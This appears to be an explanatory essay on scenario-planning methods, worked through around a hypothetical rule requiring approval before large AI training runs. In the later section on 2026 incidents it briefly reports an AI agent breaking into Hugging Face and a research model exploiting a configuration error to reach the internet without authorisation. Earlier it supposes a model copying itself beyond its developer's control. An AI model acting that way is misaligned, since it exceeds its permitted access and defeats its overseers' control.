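# Building scenarios of advanced AI around a focal event: tension-based and push-pull methods

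## What a scenario is, and how forecasts become scenarios

In futures studies, the field that examines how the future may differ from the present, a scenario is an account of one possible course of events. Planners write and compare several scenarios so that they can prepare for more than one outcome. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed the practice in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Companies and ministries adopted it later, and computer scientists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

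Unlike a scenario, a forecast is a statement of how likely an outcome is, or what value a quantity will have, by a given date. There are many forecasts about AI, but collecting them does not show how one development would affect another. One way to connect them is to pick a single future event, work out what would make it more or less likely, and write scenarios for the different ways things could go.

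### Forecasts and scenarios

According to the encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, Eric Jantsch defined a forecast in 1967 as a probabilistic statement about the future, made with relatively high confidence. An AI forecaster might say, "There is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2027 some developer will train a model with ten times the computing power of any model that exists today." After that date, anyone can check whether such a model exists. One outcome cannot show whether a 30% forecast was right, but about thirty out of a hundred such forecasts should come true.

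In 1967, Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who made scenarios famous, and his co-author Wiener described a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future" (quoted in Spaniol and Rowland, 2018, *The Scenario Planning Paradox*). Later definitions add conditions. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) compared the definitions in use and concluded that a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and is one of a set of meaningful alternatives. In a short AI scenario, for example, a developer trains a model far larger than any before it, a rival rushes out its own model to keep up, the rival's model shuts down a hospital network, and the government suspends large training runs for six months.

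Nobody has to believe that events will unfold exactly this way. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and any further uncertain detail would lower that figure. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, because detail makes it easier to picture. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, and Schoemaker studied its role in scenario planning in 1993, with business students as subjects. Because a detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written, it makes a poor prediction, and planners compare several.

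In a 2007 review, *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins distinguish scenarios that describe a future state, such as a day in the life of someone in 2040, from "future histories" that tell how such a state came about. Scenarios around a dated event are mostly future histories, since the reader needs to see what led up to the event and what followed.

Forecasts are commonly thought to suit stable conditions. CSF's *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a text from a foresight unit in the Singapore government, says that prediction works while patterns hold and foresight helps when they break. Planners thinking about AI have a further reason to want both forecasts and scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models that start from computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends,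 and finds that most forecasting methods try to predict when a system will demonstrate some capability. Fewer deal directly with deployment or with changes in society, so someone who wants to know how governments will react to AI has fewer ready-made forecasts to draw on. The same report suggests narrative methods for thinking about qualitative breaks from a trend.

### Focal events, turning points and tensions

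A focal event is the one dated, checkable event around which an analyst builds a set of scenarios. The example from here on, called the approval rule, is that by 31 December 2028 the US, China, the EU or the UK has a binding rule in force that requires a public authority's approval before the largest AI training runs can start. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, so a developer would need permission before the model existed.

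A turning point is an event after which the likely outcomes, or the choices still open, differ greatly from before. For example, if a model copies itself onto computers that its developer can neither find nor switch off, the developer can no longer withdraw it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts in which people lose influence to AI in small, steady steps, arguing that social mechanisms can redirect a course that looks gradual. A trend may reverse, or a single catastrophe may change a society permanently, and both are difficult to detect with quantitative models. A focal event may or may not be a turning point. The approval rule could change the whole industry, or it could have so many exemptions that developers carry on as before.

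A tension is a pair of forces or aims that each keep the other from being fully realised. A government may want its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals but also want time to inspect each large model before training starts. Every month of inspection reduces the companies' lead. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), a project that used novellas to explore AI futures, treats such tensions as drivers toward different societies. For example, a dispute over paternalistic AI could end in an efficient order that puts stability above people's freedom to act. The paper presents the stories as provocations, and their effect on readers had not yet been tested.

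### Probability, conditional probability and odds

Probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Suppose, for illustration, that a group of experts assigns a probability of 0.20 to the approval rule and 0.25 to a serious AI accident, meaning one that causes more than a billion dollars of damage before the end of 2027.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The experts think that after a serious accident the rule would have an even chance, which analysts write as P(rule | accident) = 0.50. These three numbers already fix a fourth, because the overall probability of the rule has to be the average of its probability with and without an accident, each weighted by how likely that case is:

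P(rule) = P(rule | accident) × P(accident) + P(rule | no accident) × P(no accident)

0.20 = 0.50 × 0.25 + P(rule | no accident) × 0.75

The missing value is 0.10. An expert who gave 0.20 for the case without an accident would contradict the other answers. Bishop and colleagues note that experts' estimates often violate the equation, and that the French futurist Michel Godet wrote a program to adjust the estimates until they satisfy it.

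Odds express the same information as a ratio, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4, and a probability of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. The accident therefore multiplies the odds of the rule by 4, and this factor is the odds ratio. Analysts like to multiply odds because odds have no upper limit. Doubling a probability of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is impossible, but doubling the corresponding odds of 1.5 gives 3, a probability of 0.75. Statisticians often compute an odds ratio by comparing the case with the accident to the case without it, which here gives 9, since the odds without an accident are only 1 to 9. The factor of 4 instead starts from the forecast the experts made before anyone knew whether an accident would happen, so it is the one to use to update that forecast when news of an accident arrives.

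The same figures yield the outlines of four scenarios.

| Course of events | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, then the rule | 0.25 × 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Accident, no rule | 0.25 × 0.50 | 0.125 |
| No accident, the rule all the same | 0.75 × 0.10 | 0.075 |
| No accident, no rule | 0.75 × 0.90 | 0.675 |

An analyst who kept only the most likely line would write about a world with neither an accident nor a rule. The third line is worth attention despite its low probability. It accounts for 0.075 of the rule's total probability of 0.20, so in more than a third of the cases where the rule is adopted, something other than a serious accident must have caused it. That cause can't be worked out from the probabilities. To write the scenario, the analyst has to look for other forces, perhaps an election or a deal between governments, and then ask the experts about those too.

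### Three traditions

Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sorted scenario methods into three schools. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, labels each school by its most important quality: plausibility for intuitive logics, preference for la prospective, and probability for probabilistic modified trends.

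Intuitive logics grew out of Kahn's work at RAND and took its best-known form at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Spaniol and Rowland report that Shell began a study of the year 2000 in 1967 and had made scenarios an established part of its planning by 1972. Pierre Wack, who led much of this work, wanted scenarios to make managers question their own picture of the business. A scenario counts as plausible, without a numerical estimate, if well-informed people can follow the causes from step to step and accept that events could go that way. An AI company using this method would write one account in which the approval rule takes effect and another in which it fails, then ask whether its investment plans would work in both. However, people judge plausibility by what they have already seen, so the method may rule out too much when a technology changes within months.

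Gaston Berger, a philosopher and civil servant, founded la prospective, the French scenario tradition, in the 1950s. After his death in 1960, his research centre applied the approach to education, the environment and regional planning. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, describes it as a response to the perceived failings of predictions from quantitative models. According to the encyclopedia entry *Scenario planning*, Berger's scenarios were normative, meaning that they described a desirable future to guide public policy. The scenario must also be reachable. Julien, Lamonde and Latouche (1975), in *La méthode des scénarios en prospective*, define the method as simulating the events that bring a system to a new state, step by step and plausibly. A ministry in this tradition might start from a working system of approvals in 2035 and ask who would have to do what, beginning now,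 to get there.

Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon started the third school in the United States. Its members calculate how probable a scenario is. Their two main tools are trend impact analysis, which extends a past trend and then adjusts it for possible events, and cross-impact analysis, which estimates how one event changes the probability of others. Bishop and colleagues remark that the two have little in common beyond their inventors and their use of numbers. For the approval rule, an analyst of this school would produce something like the table above, with many more events. The calculation is only as good as the trend and expert estimates used, and both can go out of date quickly in AI.

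The schools overlap more than their labels suggest. Wack trained in the French school before he became the leading figure at Shell. Godet, who carried on Berger's work, built software that ranks scenarios by probability, although the tradition began partly in protest against quantitative prediction. *Scenario Planning Evolution in Two Parallel Paths* (Ghazinoory, Golkar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the contrast between Shell and la prospective to their surroundings: Shell's planners served managers who needed to talk through uncertainty, while the French served a state that planned centrally and valued formal method. Plausible, wanted and probable are more useful as three tests that an analyst can apply to the same scenario than as labels for separate schools. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) supports this reading by classifying scenarios according to whether the user needs to know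 what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. Someone working on the approval rule will eventually need a probability for the event, a believable path to it, and a view on whether it would be good.

### How much order there is in the field

Bishop and colleagues sorted the scenario techniques in use into eight categories with 23 variations. The categories are unaided judgement, trend baselines, elaboration of ready-made scenarios, event sequences, backcasting (starting from a future state and working backward), dimensions of uncertainty, cross-impact analysis and computer modelling. They also found more than two dozen definitions of a scenario. Most methods included guidance on producing a scenario's core idea but very little on writing the story, a gap that matters to anyone who wants to turn forecasts into scenarios.

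Scholars disagree about what this variety means. In *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, Spaniol and Rowland observe that for more than a decade scholars have opened papers by complaining that scenario work has chaotic methods and hardly any theory, and have then added to the disorder by proposing another theory or classification. If the complaint is true, they argue, researchers should run empirical studies and discard the methods that perform badly. If it is false, researchers should stop repeating it and treat the variety as a strength. In their other article, they take the second view on definitions and find no real confusion about what a scenario is. Crawford rejects the charge that new classifications only add to the chaos, and offers one that combines the earlier attempts. Spaniol and Rowland call empirical studies such as Schoemaker's rare exceptions, so a user choosing between two techniques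 will find many descriptions but little evidence about which gives better results.

Computer scientists have added their own terms. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) screened 555 records from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, published between January 2015 and January 2025, and kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. AI was the main subject of 21 of these, all but one of which appeared in 2022 or later. The papers used six names for the method, and 33 of them called it "speculative design", a label that people in futures studies would seldom search for. Most often, the aim was to learn what users and other affected people need and value (22 papers). The other aims were to let marginalised groups imagine technology (12), provoke ethical reflection (10), anticipate threats (10)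 and explore reactions to new devices (5). None of the five aims was to estimate how likely an event is. The search terms favoured design research, so the count is weak evidence about AI policy or forecasting, but scenario writers and forecasters in computing seem to have little to do with each other.

### What "tension-based" and "push-pull" mean

Neither "tension-based" nor "push-pull" appears to have a standard definition. Bishop and colleagues list neither among their categories and variations, and the contents of the British government's *The Futures Toolkit* include driver mapping, backcasting and ten other tools but nothing under either name. The closest method is in *Futures Triangle 2.0*, which sets scenarios against the pulls, pushes and weights of the Futures Triangle. The Futures Triangle looks for tensions between these forces, and Wahab, Malik and Talib trace it to a 1997 workshop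 in *Two Decades of the Futures Triangle (2003–2024)*. The two terms are best understood as names for a family of established methods that work in similar ways. These methods share an old idea. Lawrence Wilkinson, in a guide excerpted by Nova (2006) in *How to build foresight scenarios*, wrote that the purpose of scenario planning is to make visible the large forces that push the future in different directions.

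Tension-based and push-pull methods address different questions. In push-pull work, the analyst asks what changes the probability of one event. For the approval rule, a serious accident would probably raise the probability and fierce competition between the US and China would probably lower it. Push-pull work includes cross-impact analysis and branch analysis. In branch analysis, the analyst draws the event as a fork and follows the consequences along each branch. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* recommends this for known turning points such as elections and referendums. A push is a present trend, a pull is an image of the future that people try to reach or avoid, and a weight is an inherited constraint. Any of the three can make the event more or less likely.

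In tension-based work, the analyst asks which opposed forces separate the outcomes. The best-known relative is the two-axis matrix, which crosses two uncertainties to give four scenarios. Two forces form a tension when each stands in the way of the other, which takes more than moving a probability in opposite directions. An accident might make the approval rule more likely and a crowded parliamentary calendar might make it less likely, but neither obstructs the other. The wish to lead in AI and the wish to inspect models before training do obstruct each other. That tension can also shape what happens after the rule takes effect. The authority may approve every application within a week or refuse most of them, depending on whether the wish to lead or the wish to inspect prevails. A forecaster would score both outcomes as the same event, but developers would face very different conditions in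 each.

The analyst first words the approval rule so that two people looking at the same facts on 31 December 2028 would agree on whether it had happened. The analyst then maps the forces that act toward and away from it, sets a baseline from past trends, adjusts that baseline for possible events, collects expert judgements, and calculates how the events change one another's probability. From the many possible combinations, the analyst chooses a few scenarios that differ in important ways, writes out what happens before and after the rule in each, and uses them to decide what to watch for and which policies would work across them.

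## Choosing the focal event

The analyst will ask how every force, trend and expert estimate relates to the focal event. A poor choice of event therefore spoils the scenarios, however careful the remaining steps are.

### Four tests

The outcome of a good focal event is still open, much depends on it, someone can still influence it, and people can check by a stated date whether the event happened.

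People can check whether an event has happened only if they all read its wording the same way, and small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though to most people the two would sound like much the same event. Even under a single definition, changing the framing could move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

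An outcome is open if informed people could believe either result. The probability does not have to be near 50%. The RAND report notes that military planners need a plan for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. But an event that is practically certain, such as the release of another chatbot before 2028, leaves nothing to explore.

To find out whether much depends on the event, the analyst can list the decisions the scenarios' users would make if it happened and if it did not. If in either case a ministry would hire the same inspectors and a developer would order the same chips, the event is a poor focus.

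Influence matters because officials tend to ignore forecasts that have no bearing on their own choices. In the RAND report's example, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Users also differ in how much influence they have over an event. A legislator can vote on the approval rule, while a hospital that buys AI software can only prepare for it.

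The tests can conflict. Anyone can check whether a government has published a report on AI, but the report may change very little. Humanity's loss of control over AI would change almost everything, but people might never agree on the day it happened.

### Turning a vague hope into the approval rule

Suppose a ministry proposes the event "the world takes AI safety seriously". Reasonable people could already disagree about whether this has happened. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few days later six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An optimist would count both as evidence that it has, while a pessimist would reply that the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super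 Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and that governments can talk for years without requiring anything of a developer.

The analyst can make "the world takes AI safety seriously" more specific one phrase at a time. "The world" becomes at least one of the US, China, the EU and the UK. "Takes seriously" becomes having a binding rule in force, because anyone can look up a law. "AI safety" becomes the single duty to get a public authority's approval before starting the largest training runs. Finally, the analyst adds a deadline of 31 December 2028.

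The repair excludes some outcomes that many people would describe as the world taking AI safety seriously. For example, the focal event would not have happened if all four jurisdictions made developers pay for every accident but let them train without permission.

Recent laws and bills supply most of the borderline cases that the analyst has to settle in advance:

- A voluntary promise does not count, even when a president signs it, so the September accord falls short.
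- A power to stop a system later does not count. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The company could still train the system without asking anyone.
- Approval before release does not count, because the model exists by then. A Senate draft that Stan described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would qualify only if the government could use its blocking power before training began.
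- A ban does not count while no authority can grant permission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place, as Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies would also need government authorisation to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The focal event would occur once the agency could authorise individual runs.
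- The law of a single American state does not count, because a developer could train elsewhere. The best-known state laws do not require permission anyway. From January 2027 large developers must register with New York, publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- A licence for equipment does not count. In November 2026 the US widened its licensing of exports of advanced chips and of remote access to computing power, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains. Suppliers and data centres need these licences to serve certain foreign customers, but an American developer does not need one to start a training run at home.
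- A law that has passed but does not yet apply on the deadline does not count. In the EU the gap can be long: Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes how the Union moved its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The analyst also has to define "largest". A fixed threshold soon goes out of date, and legislators have not agreed on one. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the oversight of advanced AI, sets it at 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the AI Kill Switch Act uses a training cost of $100 million. In the worked example, a rule qualifies if it would cover a training run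 as large as the largest on public record at the end of 2027.

Under this wording, neither the US nor the EU had an approval rule by early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the American states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The Sanders–Casar bill was in committee, and The Standard reported that Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Legal 500 mentions no duty to ask permission before training. There is no sign of an approval rule in the UK or China either, but the evidence is thinner, so the analyst should check the law in both countries again before asking experts for a probability.

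### Four kinds of turning point

The approval rule is a public rule, but an analyst could also build scenarios around a capability threshold, an incident, or a developer's own decision to stop.

A natural choice of capability threshold is the point at which AI systems do most AI research. After that, each new generation of systems might arrive before governments had responded to the last one. The RAND report includes a 50% share of automated research among its suggested triggers for revising plans. This share is hard to measure because the answer depends on whether one counts researchers' hours, tasks or computing time, and the developers hold the records. Outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals, which the RAND report considers far less reliable. Their access to information may improve. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative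 Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. For now, honest analysts could disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

An incident usually has a date and a victim, which makes it easier to check. It still needs a definition of severity, and even with a threshold in dollars, investigators may argue for years about the size of a loss. Incidents also only partly meet the test of influence, because people can make one less likely but no responsible person plans to cause one. Much of an incident's importance depends on how governments and companies respond, so it usually works better as an event that changes the probability of the focal event.

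A developer can decide within a day to stop, and only a few people have to agree. This makes the decision a good focal event for a company's board, and the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) splits into its two endings at such a decision. It is a weaker choice for outsiders, who may not learn of the decision until weeks later. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October, but it issued its statement about the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer can also reverse its decision just as quickly, and its rivals may carry on.

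A public rule has a published text and a date on which it takes effect. Many people can influence it, and it binds developers who would rather not comply. But legislation is slow, and a government may pass a rule and then approve every application. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, called three years "a lifetime in AI" when objecting to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. The remark also applies to a focal event set for the end of 2028. Capabilities may have changed so much by then that a rule about training runs matters less than it does now. A ministry would still do well to choose the rule, because it can work for or against the rule and verify the result.

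### The argument about warning shots

The experts in the worked example expected a serious accident to make the approval rule much more likely. Many people share their underlying belief that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would shock governments and companies into caution.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a warning shot would leave the race to build advanced AI largely unchanged. The paper first appeared in December 2025, so Tan did not design the argument to fit the incidents of 2026. It describes two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

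Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it works safely, I the leader's investment, and D the loss that each side suffers if it fails. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower gains nothing from a success and suffers as much as the leader from a failure. To decide whether to go first, a state subtracts the follower's payoff from the leader's. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels and leaves πV − I. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/π, however large the disaster.

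With illustrative values of I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the threshold is 10/0.8 = 12.5. If AGI is worth 20, the leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lose 14 than 20. If a warning shot convinces them that the disaster would be twice as bad, the payoffs fall to −34 and −40, and leading is still better by 6.

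Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which states deploy at an expected loss. With these numbers, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, the value at which the leader would break even. The upper limit rises with D while the lower one stays fixed, so a worse disaster widens the region.

Several assumptions produce the cancellation. Both sides suffer the same loss whoever deploys, and both are equally likely to deploy safely. The model compares going first with letting the rival go first, so a state that waits does not prevent the disaster. The table gives the value of AGI above which a state, or a planner who adds up both sides' payoffs, would deploy it, first under these assumptions and then with one of them changed.

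| Situation | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Race between equally safe rivals | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Each side puts its own safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Waiting prevents the disaster | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The leader alone owes a further 200 if AGI fails | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A planner counts the losses of both sides | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The third line corresponds to Tan's account of nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. The second line is the most worrying for anyone who hopes for a warning shot. If each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, the prospect of a worse disaster gives each a stronger reason to go first. Tan observes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their own haste this way.

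The winner-take-all prize is a separate assumption that does not affect the cancellation but keeps the threshold low. If the follower received a share S of the value, the threshold would be I/((1 − 2S)π), which rises without limit as S approaches one half. Tan therefore proposes that governments make states share the prize or make the leader post collateral before deployment. Matching the planner's threshold would require collateral of 2D. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still raise the threshold.

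The result may be less general than it looks. Tan treats a warning shot as news about D, but both sides may also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they thought. That would lower their estimate of π, which does not cancel. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which both sides can sensibly hold back if the harm from failure exceeds the advantage of being first. The states in that model choose before the race begins, whereas each state in Tan's model assumes that its rival is already racing. Whether restraint is sensible therefore depends largely on whether a state believes its rival would match it.

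In the one exception Tan allows, a warning shot could work by leading governments to change the payoffs. The approval rule might change them if it stopped both sides from training without permission. But the model does not include the politics inside each state, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of the rule after an accident. It does help explain why a government might refuse to act, since a state that makes its own developers wait while its rival's carry on is choosing the follower's payoff.

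### What followed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. OpenAI said this happened during an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks. Two days after the company disclosed the breach, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

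The pause at OpenAI came after a second incident, in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The pause does not contradict Tan's model, because an incident of this kind presumably makes the responsible company lose money and trust while its rivals keep theirs, and a one-sided loss does not cancel out.

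In Congress, senators negotiated over a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Some of the pressure came from inside the industry, where staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed statements supporting the Sanders–Casar bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), although it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

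The White House chose voluntary measures. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the September accord and agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Talks with China also went ahead. Their aims include a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

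The election changed the outlook more than any of these measures. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, as Lau and colleagues report. Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

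The order of events does not establish that the July attack led to the bills, the accord and the election result. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the breach is not a plausible cause. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June, before the attack. Even the AI Kill Switch Act appeared so soon after the disclosure that its sponsors had probably begun work earlier, in which case the attack may have affected the bill's timing more than its content. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about electricity prices may have given the same answer as one worried about rogue agents. The binding federal measure of these months, the November rule on chips and remote computing, arose from rivalry with China rather than fear of an accident, and it closed a loophole that Chinese developers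 had been using.

The sequence of events is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a warning shot changes policy quickly and almost automatically. In February, according to Broadband Breakfast, the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". In November, after both incidents, Trump still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Nearly five months after the July attack, the US had new voluntary commitments but no approval rule.

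A weaker version still holds. Five months is a short time for legislation, and the new Congress had not yet met. The July attack also does not count as a serious accident in the worked example unless someone can show that it caused a loss of more than a billion dollars, so it does not refute the experts' figure of 0.50. It does suggest a better way to question them, which is to ask about each step between an accident and a rule. A bill must be introduced, pass a vote, be signed by the president and take effect, and in 2026 the American bills did not reach a vote. An expert who gives the rule an even chance after an accident should be able to say how likely each step after the bill's introduction is before the end of 2028.

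## Mapping the forces that make the event more or less likely

Once the wording of the approval rule is fixed, the analyst can ask what would help bring the rule about and what would hinder it. The Futures Triangle is a simple diagram for collecting the answers, with one corner each for pushes, pulls and weights.

### Where the triangle came from

The futurist Sohail Inayatullah drew the first triangle in January 1997, at a workshop for senior academics at Southern Cross University in Lismore, Australia. In *The Futures Triangle* (2023), he recalls trying to help the university plan its research, while academics usually thought that nothing really changed for a university. He could point to trends, such as the early internet and the growing number of foreign students, and offer a vision of a more virtual university with more choice for students. But he had no simple way to relate either to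 the university's bureaucracy, which reformers saw as a heavy weight they had to move. The sociologist Johan Galtung had suggested to him that a theory needs a visual shape to be useful, so Inayatullah put the three kinds of force on a triangle. The name first appeared in print in 2003, in an article on the future of transport, according to Wahab and colleagues.

The diagram also combines two views of history. Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist, argued that civilisations with a clear image of the future and some belief in their power to act do better than those without. The medieval historian Ibn Khaldun and the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar saw history as a cycle of struggles for power, which limits what a vision can achieve. Inayatullah wanted workshop participants to take both views seriously.

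### Filling it in

Sitra's *The Futures Triangle*, a guide from Finland's public innovation fund, describes an exercise of at least half an hour for people working alone or in groups of two to four. SessionLab's *Futures Triangle*, a guide for workshop leaders, describes a session of up to an hour for 4 to 20 participants. These sessions are long enough to collect participants' beliefs but not to check them. A ministry working on the approval rule would benefit from inviting people who expect to lose from it, such as a developer's lawyer, since they probably know the obstacles best.

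Both guides ask what draws or pushes "us" forward, and Sitra's also asks what prevents us from moving forward. These questions suit a group that already agrees on a goal. Some participants will dread the approval rule, so the analyst needs more neutral wording:

- **Push:** Which present trends affect the chance that the rule will be in force by the deadline?
- **Pull:** Which images of the future are people trying to reach or avoid, and what do those images lead them to do about the rule?
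- **Weight:** Which inherited laws, institutions, interests and habits affect the chance?

Inayatullah recommends a different kind of evidence for each corner. A push should be backed by a rising number, such as trade flows for globalisation. A pull should be something people can picture. For the weight, he relies on participants' sense of how heavy the past is. Participants usually write on sticky notes. In the United Nations Development Programme's guide *Three steps to use the Futures Triangle*, they then group related notes from different corners into themes. For example, they put a note about record migration to cities with one about a government plan for climate-resilient cities.

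The same term can belong at all three corners of the futures triangle. Inayatullah's example is globalisation, which is a measurable trend (push), an inherited system that lets companies move more freely than people (weight), and for some a vision of a world without borders (pull). Competition between the US and China is also hard to place at a single corner. The analyst can solve this by writing separate statements, such as "Both countries are spending more on AI" for the push and "Officials fear a world in which the rival controls the best systems" for the pull.

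Participants may also disagree about which image of the future belongs in the triangle, in which case Inayatullah draws a separate triangle for each image. He did this in the early 2000s with Brisbane City Council and other councils in the region, where the images were a green city without cars, a global "smart" city, a traditional city of white picket fences, and a polluted industrial city. Climate change and the environmental movement pushed toward the green city, while construction and mining interests weighed against it. New information technology pushed toward the smart city, while a long habit of thinking in terms of cars and roads weighed against it. A single averaged triangle would have hidden these differences. For the approval rule, one triangle could start from an image of inspectors stopping a dangerous model before training, and another from inspectors holding up a harmless model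 while a foreign rival catches up.

The original method has no scale for the strength of a force. In 2009, students in Singapore objected to the triangle's equal sides because they thought the weight of history made a sustainable environment unlikely, and they changed the shape to show this. Inayatullah also asks participants to act out the forces and then discuss which felt most real.

### Comparing scenarios on the triangle

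A triangle shows the forces at work, but not whether the scenarios a group builds from them differ. Fergnani's *Futures Triangle 2.0* adds a way to check this. The group takes a set of scenarios, often from a two-axis matrix, and discusses the pushes, pulls and weights in each. It then records how much each of the three matters and plots the scenarios on the triangle to check that they differ substantially.

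Suppose a group rates each corner from 0 to 3. A scenario in which an accident leads the US to adopt the approval rule might get 3 for push, 2 for pull and 1 for weight. If a scenario about a different accident and the EU gets the same ratings, the group should consider replacing one of them. A scenario in which the US and China agree on the rule without any accident might get 1 for push, 3 for pull and 1 for weight, and would add more to the set than a second accident scenario.

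Fergnani tried the procedure in a student workshop on the future of medical operations, according to Cheng and Sul (2023) in *Data-Driven Futuristic Scenarios*. A workshop like this can show that people can follow the steps. To find out whether the steps improve the scenarios, researchers would have to compare the results with those of similar groups that didn't use them. Vepsäläinen (2023) kept to the original triangle in *ECMAScript*, a history of the JavaScript programming language. He judged that version 2.0 would add little to a study of the past, but would help someone compare several plausible futures in detail.

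Version 2.0 sets weights against pushes and pulls, as if only the past held change back. This causes trouble with the approval rule. A scenario in which the rule passes could get 3 for push because of public alarm, and one in which it fails could get the same rating because of foreign competition.

### Source and direction

The social psychologist Kurt Lewin developed force-field analysis in the 1940s. The analyst lists the driving forces that favour a change opposite the restraining forces that hinder it. Lewin saw a stable situation as a balance between the two. A factory's output may stay level, for instance, because the workers' fatigue offsets the managers' demands for more. Managers could raise output by demanding still more or by reducing the fatigue. Lewin expected the first approach to create more tension, because the opposing force would still be there. By the same reasoning, a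 ministry that wants the approval rule might achieve more by promising developers a quick decision than by campaigning harder against them.

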